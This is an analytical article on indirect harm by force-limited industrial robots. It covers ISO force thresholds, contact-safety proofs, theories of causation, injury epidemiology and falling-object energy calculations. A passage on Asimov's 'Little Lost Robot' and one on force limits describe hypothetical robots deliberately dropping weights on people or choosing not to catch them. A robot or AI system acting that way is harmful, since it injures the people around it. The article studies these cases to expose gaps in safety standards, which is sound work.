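# Indirect harm by force-limited robots

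## What a force limit is and what it guarantees

A force-limited robot has a construction or control system that keeps it from pressing on a human body harder than a set amount, called the force limit. Factories use these robots, mostly arms that pick, place and fasten things, where people work within reach and a fence would get in their way. In the current international standard, the limit for the lightest class of industrial robot is 50 newtons (N), roughly the weight of a five-kilogram object.

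A robot that never pushes harder than 50 N is very unlikely to kill somebody by pushing, at least if the person is a healthy adult and the robot's surface is blunt. But robots also carry things, take up space, switch on other machines and give people information, and any of these can cause a death without a hard touch. Direct harm is injury through the robot's own contact load, which is the force and pressure that the robot, its tool or the object it holds puts on a body. Indirect harm is injury that the robot's action causes through something else. How far a force limit protects anyone depends on exactly what it measures and where its numbers come from.

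### How power and force limiting works

The older way to protect workers is to keep them and the robot apart, with a light curtain or scanner that stops the arm before anyone can reach it. Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch a person while it moves, as long as force and pressure stay below thresholds that vary by body region.

A manufacturer can limit force through the robot's design, using weak motors, light links and low speed, or through its control system, which estimates the outside force from a sensor or from changes in motor current and reacts when the estimate gets too high. This reaction begins only after contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer et al., 2024) divides a contact into two phases. The force peaks in the first half second, the transient phase. If the body part cannot get away, a quasi-static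 phase of steady squeezing follows. A controller that stops the arm when it detects contact helps with the squeezing but acts too late to do much about the peak, so the robot must already be slow enough or light enough when it hits someone.

The risk of injury also depends on whether the person can move. An arm that swings into a free hand pushes it aside, but the same arm coming down on a hand on a table traps it. Thumm and colleagues cite tests with sharp and edged tools in which serious skin injuries began at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher for a free body part than for a trapped one.

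When a safety function such as the force limit trips, the robot makes a protective stop, which is automatic, unlike the emergency stop a worker triggers by hand. Stopping is nearly always safe for an arm bolted to a bench, but it may not be for a two-legged robot, which must balance and can fall over when it loses power. According to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a separate standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, and aims to publish it around May 2028.

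### Where the thresholds come from

Many of the thresholds come from one experiment at the University of Mainz, funded by Germany's statutory accident insurers, the DGUV. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014), in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, pressed a small metal stamp against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 66. The force rose steadily until the volunteer pushed a button when it began to hurt. The researchers used pain as a proxy for injury because data on slight injuries are scarce and experimenters cannot keep increasing the force until volunteers are injured.

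The median pain threshold ranged from 15 N at the chewing muscle to 63 N at the pad of the dominant index finger. Thresholds varied widely between people. At the pad of the other index finger, the most sensitive tenth felt pain at 35 N or less, while the least sensitive tenth felt none below 102 N. Women's thresholds were about a quarter lower than men's. Injuries were rare. In 12,047 measurements, the researchers counted 16 bruises, all of which healed, and one person had grazes a few millimetres wide after forces of up to 156 N on the lower back. Muttray and colleagues conclude that the onset of pain is a safe limit for clamping and squeezing in healthy people, and they warn against applying the result to people who are ill.

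That conclusion is well supported for the 29 points, but none of them is on the eye or the front of the throat, and the stamp only squeezed. The Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, tested blows in a later study, which DGUV lists as completed in April 2018. Its researchers swung a pendulum at volunteers with increasing energy until they felt slight pain, and the combined data gave limits for 21 body parts.

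Standards writers selected particular pressure values from the distribution in the Mainz data, as DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) notes. The values first appeared in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for workplaces where people and robots share a task. In February 2025 ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, and moved most of that specification into Part 2, which covers the finished installation. Part 1 covers the robot alone. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) explains the move by saying that collaboration is a property of the application, not of the robot alone. For example, a force-limited arm can still be dangerous if its gripper holds a knife. The new edition therefore no longer uses the term "collaborative robot".

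### Class I robots

The new Part 1 also sorts robots into two classes. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, set out the three conditions for Class I, all of which a robot must meet:

- its moving parts weigh 10 kg or less;
- the point where the tool sits cannot travel faster than 250 mm/s;
- it cannot exert more than 50 N, in a test that measures clamping force downward and sideways.

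The classification depends on the hardware's maximum capability, so a powerful arm that software holds to 50 N does not qualify. If the robot's base moves, its weight counts too, which puts most mobile robots in Class II. The standard does not count the gripper, or anything it holds, as part of the robot.

In return, the controls of a Class I robot may be simpler. Engineers grade the reliability of a safety function by performance level, from a (lowest) to e. Class II robots generally need level d, but Class I robots need only level b, which a manufacturer can reach with a single control channel and no self-monitoring. The rationale is that a failure matters less in a robot too weak to do much harm. Ferraro and colleagues at Inail, the Italian insurer for workplace accidents, point out that this can be a problem for whoever builds the robot into a larger system. If the stop function runs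 through the robot and then the gripper, a level-b robot can limit the whole chain to level b, and some applications need a higher level.

The Mainz figures contradict their claim that 50 N also lies below the onset of pain at every place the Mainz group measured. At 21 of the 29 points the median threshold is under 50 N, and at the temple the least sensitive of the 100 volunteers felt pain at 51 N. Those figures are for a stamp of 1.4 square centimetres, and a broad padded surface would spread the same force over more skin. Still, a Class I robot can cause pain, though going by the bruise count, it will seldom do much worse to a healthy adult through blunt contact.

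The standard, like the experiment, is limited to healthy adults. ISO 10218 is for workplaces that are closed to the public and admit only working adults. A different standard, ISO 13482, covers robots in homes, shops and other public places. Its current edition dates from 2014. The replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still a final draft awaiting approval in mid-June 2026, eleven months after ISO had registered it for the formal vote. The testing company Intertek already advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, which suggests that people expect the standard this year but doesn't prove that it has been published.

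### The limit as a formula

Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, put the requirement in one line. Let F(t) be the size of the total contact force between robot and person at time t, and let Fmax be the largest force that is acceptable for that person in that situation. The safety margin is then

ρ(t) = 1 − F(t) / Fmax

The margin is positive when the robot is within the limit, zero when it is exactly at the limit, and negative when it has exceeded it. With Fmax at 50 N, a push of 20 N gives a margin of 0.6 and a push of 60 N gives −0.2. A robot that touches nobody has F = 0 and therefore a margin of 1, the maximum, regardless of what else it is doing.

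Even among injuries from the robot itself, the formula covers only some. Pagliarani and colleagues intend it for blunt impact and sustained contact, and they ask for further criteria for clamping, sharp edges and tools, heat, electricity and chemicals. Clamping needs its own criterion because F is a vector sum. If two gripper jaws squeeze a finger from opposite sides with 100 N each, the forces add up to roughly zero, and the margin stays near 1 while the jaws crush the finger. F is also the same for 20 N through the tip of a needle as for 20 N through a foam pad. A similar margin for pressure would distinguish them, and one can also write margins for compression, transferred energy or acceleration.

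A robot that plans its movements must predict the margin before contact, and it can be wrong about where the person will be or how the surfaces will meet. The paper therefore uses a pessimistic forecast of the smallest margin an action will produce. In validation trials, the true minimum should fall below that forecast at most a chosen fraction of the time, such as one in a hundred. The robot takes the action only if the forecast is positive, and otherwise does something simpler that its designers have defined in advance. Fmax also depends on whom the robot might touch. For contact near a premature baby's head, Pagliarani and colleagues want evidence specific to such babies, which the Mainz volunteers cannot provide.

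### What a proof of contact safety establishes

Some researchers go further than testing and prove that a robot will stay within its limits. Thumm and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich first posted the best worked-out example in December 2024. Their SARA shield is a layer of software between the motors and whatever decides the robot's movements, which may be a learned policy that nobody can inspect.

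In every control cycle, the shield takes the robot's next short planned step and adds a braking manoeuvre that ends in a full stop. It then computes every position the robot could occupy during the step and the braking, and every position each part of the person's body could reach in that time. If the two regions do not overlap, contact is impossible and the step is safe. If they do, the shield checks whether the body part could get trapped, for example against a table or between two links of the arm, and whether the robot's kinetic energy is below the threshold for that body part, kind of contact and tool shape. If the check fails, the robot carries out the most recently verified braking manoeuvre. The robot starts at rest and always has a verified way to stop, so by induction every cycle is safe.

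The thresholds are small. For a blunt surface they are 0.49 joules at the hand and 0.11 at the face, and for a hand trapped under an edge 0.02. A Class I arm at the top of its range, with all ten kilograms moving at 250 mm/s, would carry ½ × 10 × 0.25², or about 0.31 joules. By this yardstick it is gentle enough for a hand but could be too much for a face, and it is far over the figure for an edge. (The true energy would usually be lower, as not all of the arm moves at full speed.)

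Measurements support the proof. The group drove the arm against a certified force gauge with four tool shapes and settings for five body parts, five times each, and no reading exceeded its limit. In collisions with a pendulum of varying weight, the energy that reached the pendulum also stayed below the set maximum. The shield slowed the arm only slightly. In simulations with recorded human movements, the arm covered about 93 per cent of the path that an unshielded robot would have covered, compared with 59 per cent for a method that stops before any contact.

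Thumm and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the energy of the robot's contact with a person stays below the thresholds. The system must know where the person is, within a bounded error and delay. No part of the person's body may approach faster than 1.6 metres per second, and the person must not move into the robot in a way that makes the contact worse. The motors must follow their commands closely. The shield limits only the first peak of force, and a separate reaction has to deal with sustained squeezing. The proof represents the room as a set of large immovable things, such as walls, the floor and a table, that matter only because the robot could trap someone against them. The model leaves out shelves that tip over and objects that fall off the table.

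### Why engineers value the limit, and what it stands in for

Despite these qualifications, anyone with the right instrument can check a force limit, which is true of few safety requirements. A technician puts a force gauge where a hand might be, runs the arm into it and reads off the force. The test requires no model of the surroundings and no theory of the software's goals or a nearby person's intentions. For a Class I robot, the result holds even if the software is faulty, because the test measures what the hardware can do, and a bug cannot raise the limit of a 50 N arm. The SARA shield gives up some of this simplicity in exchange for speed. It needs accurate information about where people are and how the room is laid out, and its guarantee lapses if either is wrong.

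A force limit uses force, which can be measured, as a proxy for pain, and pain as a proxy for injury. Both substitutions rest on experiments in which something pressed on or struck a volunteer's body. Machinery safety defines harm more broadly. According to Pagliarani and colleagues, harm is physical injury or damage to health, and risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability. Neither definition requires that the machine touch the person it injures.

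## Direct and indirect harm

Suppose a force-limited robot works in a storeroom and somebody there gets hurt. The possible routes from the robot to the injury fit on a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The robot's action goes on the left and the person's injury on the right. Along one path, the action puts a contact load on the person's body, and the contact load injures the person. Four other paths join the same two ends without going through the contact load:

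- an object: the robot lets go of a crate, which lands on someone;
- a blocked route: the robot stops in a doorway, and someone behind it cannot get away from smoke;
- another machine: the robot presses a switch, and a baler closes on someone's arm;
- a person's belief: the robot tells an electrician that the power is off, and she takes hold of a live wire.

Direct harm occurs through contact load, and indirect harm through any of the other four paths. The test for a given case is whether the injury would still have happened if the robot's contact load had been zero and everything else had stayed the same. If not, the harm was direct. Harm that passes this test is indirect if it would not have happened without the robot's action. A crate that the arm pushes into somebody's chest does direct harm, because contact load includes the load applied by a held object. Once the gripper opens, the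 crate is a separate object, so any harm it does is indirect.

A 30 N push is within the 50 N limit for a Class I robot, but it could make someone at the top of a staircase lose their balance. If they fell and broke a hip on the stairs, the harm would still be direct by the test above, because they would not have fallen without the push. The pain thresholds from the Mainz experiment do not account for loss of balance. A force limit therefore reduces the risk of direct harm from contact loads but does not eliminate it.

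It does nothing to the other four. The chance of an injury splits into two parts:

P(injury) = P(injury through contact load) + P(injury by other paths only)

Capping a robot's force lowers the chance of injury from the force of contact, at best to zero. Suppose, for illustration, that in every million working hours a robot causes eight injuries through contact force and two in other ways. A perfect cap would still leave the two other injuries, as long as it doesn't also change what the robot drops, blocks, starts or says.

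The contact-only assumption is that a robot's actions can injure someone only through its contact load. Anyone who concludes that a robot cannot injure because it cannot press hard enough to injure is making this assumption. It is close to true for an empty-handed arm on a bare table with nothing nearby to knock over or switch on, but it becomes less accurate as the robot is given more to do. The safety proof for the SARA shield includes this assumption in its model of the room.

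### Two ideas of causation

A manufacturer could object that the four indirect paths do not belong on the graph because the robot did not cause the harm. For example, the robot only opened its gripper and gravity made the object fall, or the robot stood still and smoke killed the person. Whether the objection works depends on what it takes for one event to cause another, and philosophers have two main answers.

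In process theories, a cause has a physical connection to its effect. The best-known version, from Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe, uses conserved quantities such as energy and momentum, which objects can exchange but not create or destroy. Dowe's *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects* defines a causal process as the path through space and time of an object that has a conserved quantity, and a causal interaction as a crossing of two such paths in which the objects exchange some of that quantity. For one event to cause another, a chain of these processes and interactions must link them. A thrown rock breaks a window because it carries momentum from the hand and transfers some of it to the glass.

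Part of the purpose is to separate real processes from imitations, such as moving shadows and spots of light (*Causal Processes*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Salmon once did this by asking whether a process could carry a mark. Unlike a shadow, a rolling ball keeps a scratch. In *Causality and explanation* (1997), Salmon gave up that test and accepted conserved quantities, though he and Dowe still disagreed about causal transmission.

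Dependence theories have no such requirement. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* states the simplest one, that an event causes a separate event if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. Hardly anyone thinks this covers every case, because some causes have a backup. If two people throw rocks at a window, the rock that arrives first breaks it, even though the other rock would have broken it anyway.

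A robot arm's blow to a worker's head is a cause of the injury both under theories that define causation by dependence and under theories that define it by energy transfer. The two kinds of theory give different results when a robot blocks a doorway and the person behind it dies. She would have escaped had the robot not been there, so her death depends on its position, but no energy passes from the robot to her lungs.

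The distinction between direct and indirect harm doesn't match the distinction between harm that process theories recognise and harm that only dependence theories recognise. If the robot lifted the crate before dropping it, the robot gave the crate energy, and the crate carried that energy to somebody's head. When a robot's loudspeaker plays a message to an electrician that the power is off, sound carries energy to her ear, and her nerves and muscles seem to continue the chain. Dowe's definitions require an unbroken chain of exchanges but set no minimum size for any of them. A force limit applies only to the mechanical load where robot and body meet. So even a manufacturer who accepts a process theory has to leave some of the indirect paths on the graph.

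### Double prevention and the gun trigger

In Hall's main example, Suzy is flying a bomber to its target, with Billy as her escort. An enemy pilot approaches, and Billy shoots him down. If Billy had not fired, the pilot would have shot down Suzy and the bombing would not have happened. Hall calls this double prevention, because Billy prevents something that would itself have prevented the bombing. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, yet the fight takes place hundreds of miles from Suzy, and nothing passes from it to her plane.

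The blocked doorway has the same structure. Walking out would have prevented the person's death, and the robot prevents her from walking out.

Hall uses the story mostly to argue against the view that causation is just dependence. Suppose officers at Enemy's distant base had been about to call him home. The bombing would then no longer depend on Billy's shot, although every event in the dogfight and in Suzy's flight would be the same. Hall concludes that dependence can rest on facts outside the chain of events that produces the effect, such as the officers' intentions. He finds this hard to reconcile with the idea that the causal structure of a process belongs to the process itself.

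Anyone with a force gauge can test a robot for direct harm, but indirect harm can depend on the robot's surroundings. A robot parked in a doorway has the same position, speed and contact load during a fire as on an ordinary morning, so no measurement of the robot alone could show that it is about to cause a death by blocking the way out.

Dependence also counts too many things as causes if it passes along chains. Enemy's alarm clock woke him that morning. Without it he would have missed his patrol, so Billy's shot depends on the alarm, and the bombing depends on Billy's shot. Hall thinks it absurd to call the alarm a cause of the bombing, since it only helped create a threat that Billy then removed. Omissions make the problem worse, because if dependence were enough for causation, the causes of Hall's typing would include a meteorite's failure to hit his house. Any definition of indirect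 harm based on dependence has to deal with this problem, and formal measures of harm do so partly by comparing the robot's action with a stated alternative.

Hall answers that the word "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, and the other is what he calls production, in which one event brings about another through a continuous chain.

Jonathan Schaffer, who debates Dowe in a companion chapter, argues against process theories more directly. His best-known example is a gun. In many guns, a catch called the sear holds back a compressed spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way, the spring drives the hammer forward, and the powder goes off. The finger's energy goes into moving the sear, and none of it has to reach the bullet. Schaffer calls this causation by disconnection, because the cause works by removing something holding the effect back. This is a serious objection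 to process theories, because if every cause had to pass a conserved quantity to its effect, pulling the trigger would not cause the shot, and a gunman would not have caused his victim's death.

A gripper holding a crate over a person works like the sear in a gun, which holds the hammer back against its spring until the trigger is pulled. Opening the gripper lets the crate fall, and the energy of the fall comes from the crate's height, regardless of who put it there. Blaming gravity is therefore no better a defence for the manufacturer than blaming the spring is for someone who fires a gun.

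### The process theorist's reply

Dowe accepts that a case is not strictly causation when an omission or a prevention stands somewhere in the chain. He calls it quasi-causation, which he defines in terms of causation that could have happened. One event prevents another if it interacts with a process that would otherwise have caused the other event. An omission quasi-causes an event if some process caused the event and the missing action would have prevented it by interacting with that process. So if a robot could close a gas valve and doesn't, the gas is a cause of the poisoning that follows and the robot is a quasi-cause.

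The obvious objection is that people readily call many of these cases causation. In one of Dowe's own examples, a man holds a woman's head under water for five minutes, and everyone will say that he caused her death. But she dies because he keeps oxygen from her, so this is prevention, and therefore quasi-causation.

Dowe's explanation is that people often cannot tell causation from quasi-causation, because they don't know the mechanism. The distinction also seldom matters, because a quasi-cause can be a means to an end, raise the chance of an outcome and explain it. He adds that quasi-causation arguably tracks moral responsibility just as causation does. He thinks the distinction matters only in metaphysics.

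Whether or not this rescues the process theory, it does little to help the manufacturer. Someone who follows Dowe can deny that the robot in the doorway, strictly speaking, caused the death, but not that its position made a difference or that someone should have to answer for it.

Philosophers are still looking for a better place to draw the line. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, doubts that there is a single causal relation and would rather describe the many ways in which events are connected. Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, divides the disputed cases by timing, so that interrupting something that is already preventing an event counts as causation, but stepping in before the prevention has begun does not. On this view, opening a gripper that is holding up a crate causes the crate to fall. A robot that parks in a doorway before anyone has tried to leave would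 seem not to be a cause, even though the person trapped behind it dies of the smoke.

### Injuries that need no blow

Medicine has its own account of how injuries occur, which also involves energy. William Haddon, a physician who ran the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, wanted to study injuries the way epidemiologists study infections. An infection has an agent, such as a bacterium, without which it cannot occur. In 1961 the psychologist James Gibson proposed that the agent of injury is energy, in mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical form. Haddon recalls in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* that he came to much the same idea three months later without having read Gibson.

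Haddon, however, added a second class of injuries, in which something interferes with the body's normal exchange of energy rather than delivering too much of it. Water does this in drowning, and carbon monoxide and cyanide do it in poisoning. He also attributed frostbite to the absence of heat the body needs, and he suggested the term "negative agents" for such missing things. Both classes are still used. The case definition in *Head Injury Prevalence in a Population of Injured Patients Seeking Care*, a study of patients in Ghana, covers both sudden exposure to intolerable levels of energy and the lack of a vital element such as air, as in strangulation, drowning or freezing.

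Haddon called the things that bring energy to the body "vehicles". A live wire carries electricity, a hot rivet carries heat, and a moving object carries mechanical energy. A force limit controls one vehicle, the robot, and one form of energy. Haddon stressed that the body can tolerate a great deal of energy if it arrives slowly enough, and a force limit relies on this. Astronauts gain and lose huge amounts of energy during a flight without injury because the exchange is slow enough to keep the forces on them below the injury threshold.

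No such threshold exists for interference. Someone trapped in a room with carbon monoxide can die without being subjected to any force, and someone shut in a cold store is harmed by losing energy as heat. The most obvious way for a robot to cause such injuries is to block an exit, which it can do without applying any force to the person.

In the second class, limits on contact load can also fail to prevent direct harm. A robot could hold a plastic sheet over a sleeping baby's face with a force of less than one newton. The harm is direct, because the baby would breathe if the robot's contact load were zero. But the load is far below any limit based on pain, and lowering the limit would hardly help, since it takes so little force to keep a sheet in place.

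### Why a push seems worse than a switch

The contact-only assumption is easy to break, but it may be attractive partly because people judge killing by hand more harshly than killing by other means. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, using a factor they call personal force. A person applies personal force when the force that hits the victim comes from that person's own muscles, as in a push with the hands or with a pole. Firing a gun does not count, because an explosion supplies the force. Dropping a weight on someone by releasing a lever does not count either, because gravity supplies the force.

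In the first experiment, people recruited in public places in New York and Boston each read one of four versions of a dilemma. A runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless a man named Joe sends a sixth, who is wearing a heavy backpack, off a footbridge and into its path. Joe pushes him with his hands in one version (154 readers) and with a pole in another (72). In the other two, Joe opens a trapdoor with a switch that is either next to the victim (160) or some distance away (82). Readers rated how morally acceptable Joe's action was on a nine-point scale.

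Whether Joe used his hands or the pole made no significant difference, and neither did the distance to the switch. But readers judged pushing with the pole less acceptable than using the nearby switch, by 0.40 standard deviations (p = .006). Muscular force therefore seemed to matter, while touch and distance did not. An online test with 91 people gave a similar result. In that test, someone had to get a passenger off a speedboat to save five others, and the passenger could not swim. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), pushing him out by hand scored 2.28 on average and pushing him with an oar 2.33. Accelerating so that he fell off the back scored 3.3.

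Greene and colleagues then asked whether intention changes the effect. They gave 366 people one of four new trolley cases, in which the victim's death was either a means of saving the five or a side effect, with or without personal force. Only one case stood out as less acceptable than the rest, the one in which Joe deliberately pushes somebody out of his way. When he merely collided with the victim while running for the switch, readers were no harsher than when he turned the trolley from a distance. (The manuscript reports no overall effect of personal force and gives F = 4.85 and p = .29, which cannot both be right, since an F that large would mean a p of about .03. The finding about intention doesn't rest on that figure.)

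A reanalysis of 19 older dilemmas, rated on the speedboat scale, supports the same conclusion. When the harm was a means to an end, the average rating was 2.92 with personal force and 3.58 without. When it was a side effect, the averages were 4.53 with personal force and 4.25 without, but this difference was not significant.

The distinction these readers made is close to the one between direct and indirect harm, and the crate, the switch and the gun all fall on the side they judged less harshly. This may help explain why people see a robot that can't push hard as harmless, though the readers judged only human agents, not machines. The experiments also give little support for treating force as special in safety engineering, because most robot accidents are unplanned, and personal force made no clear difference to how readers judged unplanned harm.

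The readers' judgements do not show that muscular force makes an act worse, either. Greene (2016) calls the research an approximate descriptive solution to the trolley problem, which is a claim about how people judge. According to Cushman and Greene (2011), people tend to regard direct physical force as morally irrelevant, even though their intuitions respond to it.

### The dropped weight in "Little Lost Robot"

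Isaac Asimov's 1947 story "Little Lost Robot" describes a case that is hard to fit into any of these distinctions. In his stories, the First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Researchers on an asteroid work near radiation that people can tolerate for a while but that destroys robots almost at once, and their robots keep rushing in to rescue them. The manufacturer therefore supplies a few robots whose First Law forbids injuring people but leaves out the part about inaction.

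Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, sees how such a robot could kill. It could let go of a heavy weight above someone, knowing that it was quick enough to catch the weight in time. The shorter law would permit this because the release alone would injure nobody. Once the weight was falling, the robot could decide not to catch it, since the shorter law also permits inaction.

Many people hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it and, for example, that pushing someone into a river is worse than walking past someone who is drowning. Calvin's robot seems to turn a killing into a case of allowing harm by splitting it into two steps, letting go of a weight it could catch and then not catching it. This fails if the robot never intends to catch the weight. It is then dropping a weight on a person, and its ability to catch the weight no more excuses it than good brakes excuse a driver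 who aims at a pedestrian.

The case is harder to classify if the robot releases the weight intending to catch it, then changes its mind during the fall. A bystander with equally quick hands who stood still would be allowing the death, but the robot also released the weight, so the death depends on both its release and its failure to catch. Dowe would call the failure to catch a quasi-cause, and by Skow's test the release is a cause, since the robot was holding the weight up until it let go. It seems best to call the whole sequence doing harm. Someone who thinks that each moment needs its own verdict could say that the robot did something harmless and then allowed a death, but the person would still have died because of how the robot behaved.

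The contact force between robot and person is zero while the robot holds the weight and while the weight falls. It is also zero when the weight hits, because the robot is no longer holding it. The safety margin under a force limit therefore stays at 1 throughout, just as it would if the robot caught the weight.

The limits on a Class I robot would stop it from catching most falling weights. A weight in free fall passes the 250 mm/s speed limit after about three millimetres, so the arm could not catch up with it, and the robot would need a second hand already underneath. Once a robot this slow lets go, it can rarely prevent the death, so the question of whether it later allowed the death hardly arises.

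Asimov's shortened law is still much stricter than a force limit. It forbids injuring people by any means, so the robot in Calvin's example can release a weight above someone only because it is able to catch it in time, and the harm comes when it then chooses not to. A robot with only a force limit could wait until somebody walked underneath and open its gripper to drop the weight on them.

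## Moving, dropping and releasing heavy objects

The energy of a falling crate or a runaway trolley comes mostly from its height before the robot touched it. Once somebody has put the crate on a high shelf or wheeled the trolley to the top of a ramp, the robot may need very little force to set it moving.

### Energy gain

The work a robot does on an object is the force it applies times the distance the object moves in that direction, so 20 N over 0.2 m is 4 joules. Energy gain compares this work with the harm it can do:

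energy gain = energy that reaches the victim / work the robot did to release it

When a robot arm swings into someone, the gain is at most about 1, because the arm's kinetic energy came from its own motors. A Class I robot carries at most about 0.3 J, so its blow can't deliver more than that.

Suppose the same robot slides a 5 kg box 0.2 m along a shelf until it goes over the edge. If the coefficient of friction (the ratio of friction to weight) is 0.4, the robot has to push with 0.4 × 5 × 9.81, or 19.6 N, and does 3.9 J of work. If the shelf is 3 m high, the box reaches the floor with 5 × 9.81 × 3, or 147 J, of kinetic energy, so the gain is 37.5. The box's mass cancels, so for a box pushed a distance d off a shelf of height h, with friction coefficient μ, the gain is h / (μd).

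The third example is a loaded trolley weighing 200 kg. Rolling resistance opposes its motion, as friction does for a sliding box. On a hard floor this resistance might be 0.015 of the trolley's weight, so a force of 29.4 N keeps it moving. Pushing it one metre to the top of a ramp takes about 29 J. If the ramp drops 0.5 m, gravity then supplies up to 981 J, of which rolling resistance dissipates about 175 J on a ramp six metres long.

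| What the robot does | Force | Robot's work | Energy released | Energy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits someone with its arm | 50 N or less | 0.3 J | 0.3 J | 1 |
| Slides a 5 kg box off a 3 m shelf | 19.6 N | 3.9 J | 147 J | 37.5 |
| Rolls a 200 kg trolley 1 m onto a ramp | 29.4 N | 29 J | up to 981 J | up to 33 |

The last two gains assume the worst case, in which all the energy reaches the victim. A trolley that hits somebody in the open will push them along and transfer only part of its energy, but it could transfer nearly all of it to someone with their back to a wall.

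Gain also depends heavily on where the object starts. If the trolley is already 10 cm from the slope, the robot does only 3 J of work and the gain is over 300. Opening a gripper takes almost no work, so even a dropped paper clip has a very high gain. A high gain means that the robot's effort is a poor guide to the energy it releases, but whether anyone gets hurt depends on the amount of energy, not on the gain.

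### Moving a large load with a small force

Workplace guidance on pushing and pulling is roughly consistent with the trolley figure. According to Gloucestershire County Council's *Good handling techniques for lifting*, moving a load on a flat floor with well-maintained wheels takes a force of at least 2 per cent of its weight. That is 39 N for 200 kg, which is under 50 N. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that soft or uneven floors, badly positioned wheels and slopes all increase the force. Pushing this trolley up a ramp that rises one metre in twelve would take about 190 N, so a robot limited to 50 N could not do it, but the robot could easily start the trolley down the same ramp. Wells (2017) advises people who push loads to keep a steady pace so that the load does not "run away".

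A force limit does put some ceiling on the energy, because it restricts how heavy an object the robot can shift. A robot that can push with a force F can slide an object weighing up to F / μ, which after a fall of height h carries

E = F × h / μ

A robot pushing with 50 N can slide a box of nearly 13 kg off a 3 m shelf if the friction coefficient is 0.4, and the box lands with 375 J of energy. The same push could send a 340 kg load on wheels, with a rolling resistance coefficient of 0.015, over a 3 m drop, and the load would land with 10,000 J.

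A lever lets a force-limited robot move objects that are too heavy for it to push directly. If the long end of a crowbar is ten times as far from the pivot as the short end, a robot that pushes the long end with 50 N applies 500 N at the short end, enough to slide a 127 kg crate across the same shelf. The lever doesn't change the energy gain, because the robot has to move the long end ten times as far as the short end moves.

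It takes even less to topple an unstable stack. Suppose a 30 kg sheet of board leans against a wall at 5 degrees from vertical. A pull of about 13 N at the top edge brings it upright, after which it falls outwards on its own. The fall releases about 260 times the energy supplied by the pull, a gain of 1 / (1 − cos 5°) that doesn't depend on the sheet's size or weight. OSHA's *Employee killed, another injured when struck by boards*, a record from the US workplace safety regulator, describes such a fall in 1992, with no robot involved. Two workers were looking through sheets of plywood and particle board against a wall and had moved four or five when the sheets tipped over and knocked them down. One man hit his head on the steel table of a saw and died three hours later.

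A machine can also tip over something it isn't trying to move. In 1991, a forklift driver was picking up a concrete barricade at the edge of a trench about 17 feet deep when the forks caught on another one, according to OSHA's *Employee injured when struck by concrete barricade pieces*. The second barricade, weighing about two tons, fell into the trench and broke up, and the pieces hit a worker at the bottom. A force-limited robot is far weaker than a forklift, but its arm can snag objects in the same way, and lighter objects near an edge take less force to dislodge.

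### How much energy injures

The oil and gas industry widely uses the DROPS calculator, named after the industry group that endorses it, to estimate how severely a falling object is likely to injure someone. The calculator is a chart of the object's mass against the distance it falls. The American Wind Energy Association's *Dropped Objects Impact Exercise* (2021) defines four severity classes for such a chart: slight (first aid at most), minor (medical treatment beyond first aid), major (time off work) and fatality.

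A simpler rule uses energy alone. Axess Digital's *Information Document*, a guide to inspection software that includes the calculator, puts the threshold at 40 J. A blunt object with at least that much energy is likely to cause an injury that needs more than first aid if it hits someone without protective equipment. The box's 147 J is well above this. Even if it struck the head of someone standing under the shelf, after falling only about 1.3 m, it would carry 64 J. The trolley's 981 J is far higher, though the rule was not made for rolling trolleys. The robot's own 0.3 J is less than a hundredth of the threshold.

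It is harder to say whether the box would kill someone. According to Stop Drop Tooling's *DROPS Calculator*, the chart rates a 1.5 kg hammer falling 7.5 m, with about 110 J of energy, as a potential fatality. (The company sells tool tethers, so it has an interest in alarming figures.) The box has more energy than that hammer, but the chart takes mass and height separately, so two objects with the same energy may fall in different classes.

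DROPS's *Reliable Securing* (2017) explains that the chart is only a rough guide, meant for blunt objects and people wearing a hard hat, safety boots and eye protection. It uses the full distance to the ground, without subtracting the person's height, because people may be crouching or lying down. People in a shop or a kitchen don't wear hard hats, so the chart would probably understate their risk.

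Explosives engineers use 79 J as their threshold for a hazardous fragment. The slides *Comparison of the NATO 79 J hazardous fragment* (2026) describe a more detailed model for small fragments that pierce the body, in which the injury depends on mass, speed, density and shape. This is a reason not to treat any single number of joules as a dividing line. Ordinary building materials can still kill when they fall. OSHA's *Employee dies when struck by falling board* records the 1995 death of a worker whose skull was fractured when a two-by-four fell off a roof onto his head.

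### What a limit on the held object catches

If an arm presses the 5 kg box against a worker's chest, a force limit that accounts for the box will stop the arm. Such a limit also helps prevent broken bones when a heavy payload moves against a hard surface, a hazard listed in *Potential Risks* by Doosan Robotics, which makes arms that work beside people.

Force limiting works less well for impacts. A sensor in the arm measures the force between the arm and the load, which may differ greatly from the force between the load and a person. The trolley, pushed at 0.25 m/s, carries 6.25 J of kinetic energy, twenty times as much as the arm. It would keep rolling into a person's shin even if the arm stopped at the first touch.

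A robot's force limit cannot restrain an object once the gripper has released it. When the gripper drops a 5 kg box, a sensor in the wrist registers the removal of a 49 N load. The box then falls for about 0.8 seconds, and if a person's body stops it within two centimetres, the average force is more than 7,000 N. None of that force passes through the robot, and a protective stop at this point would not stop the box.

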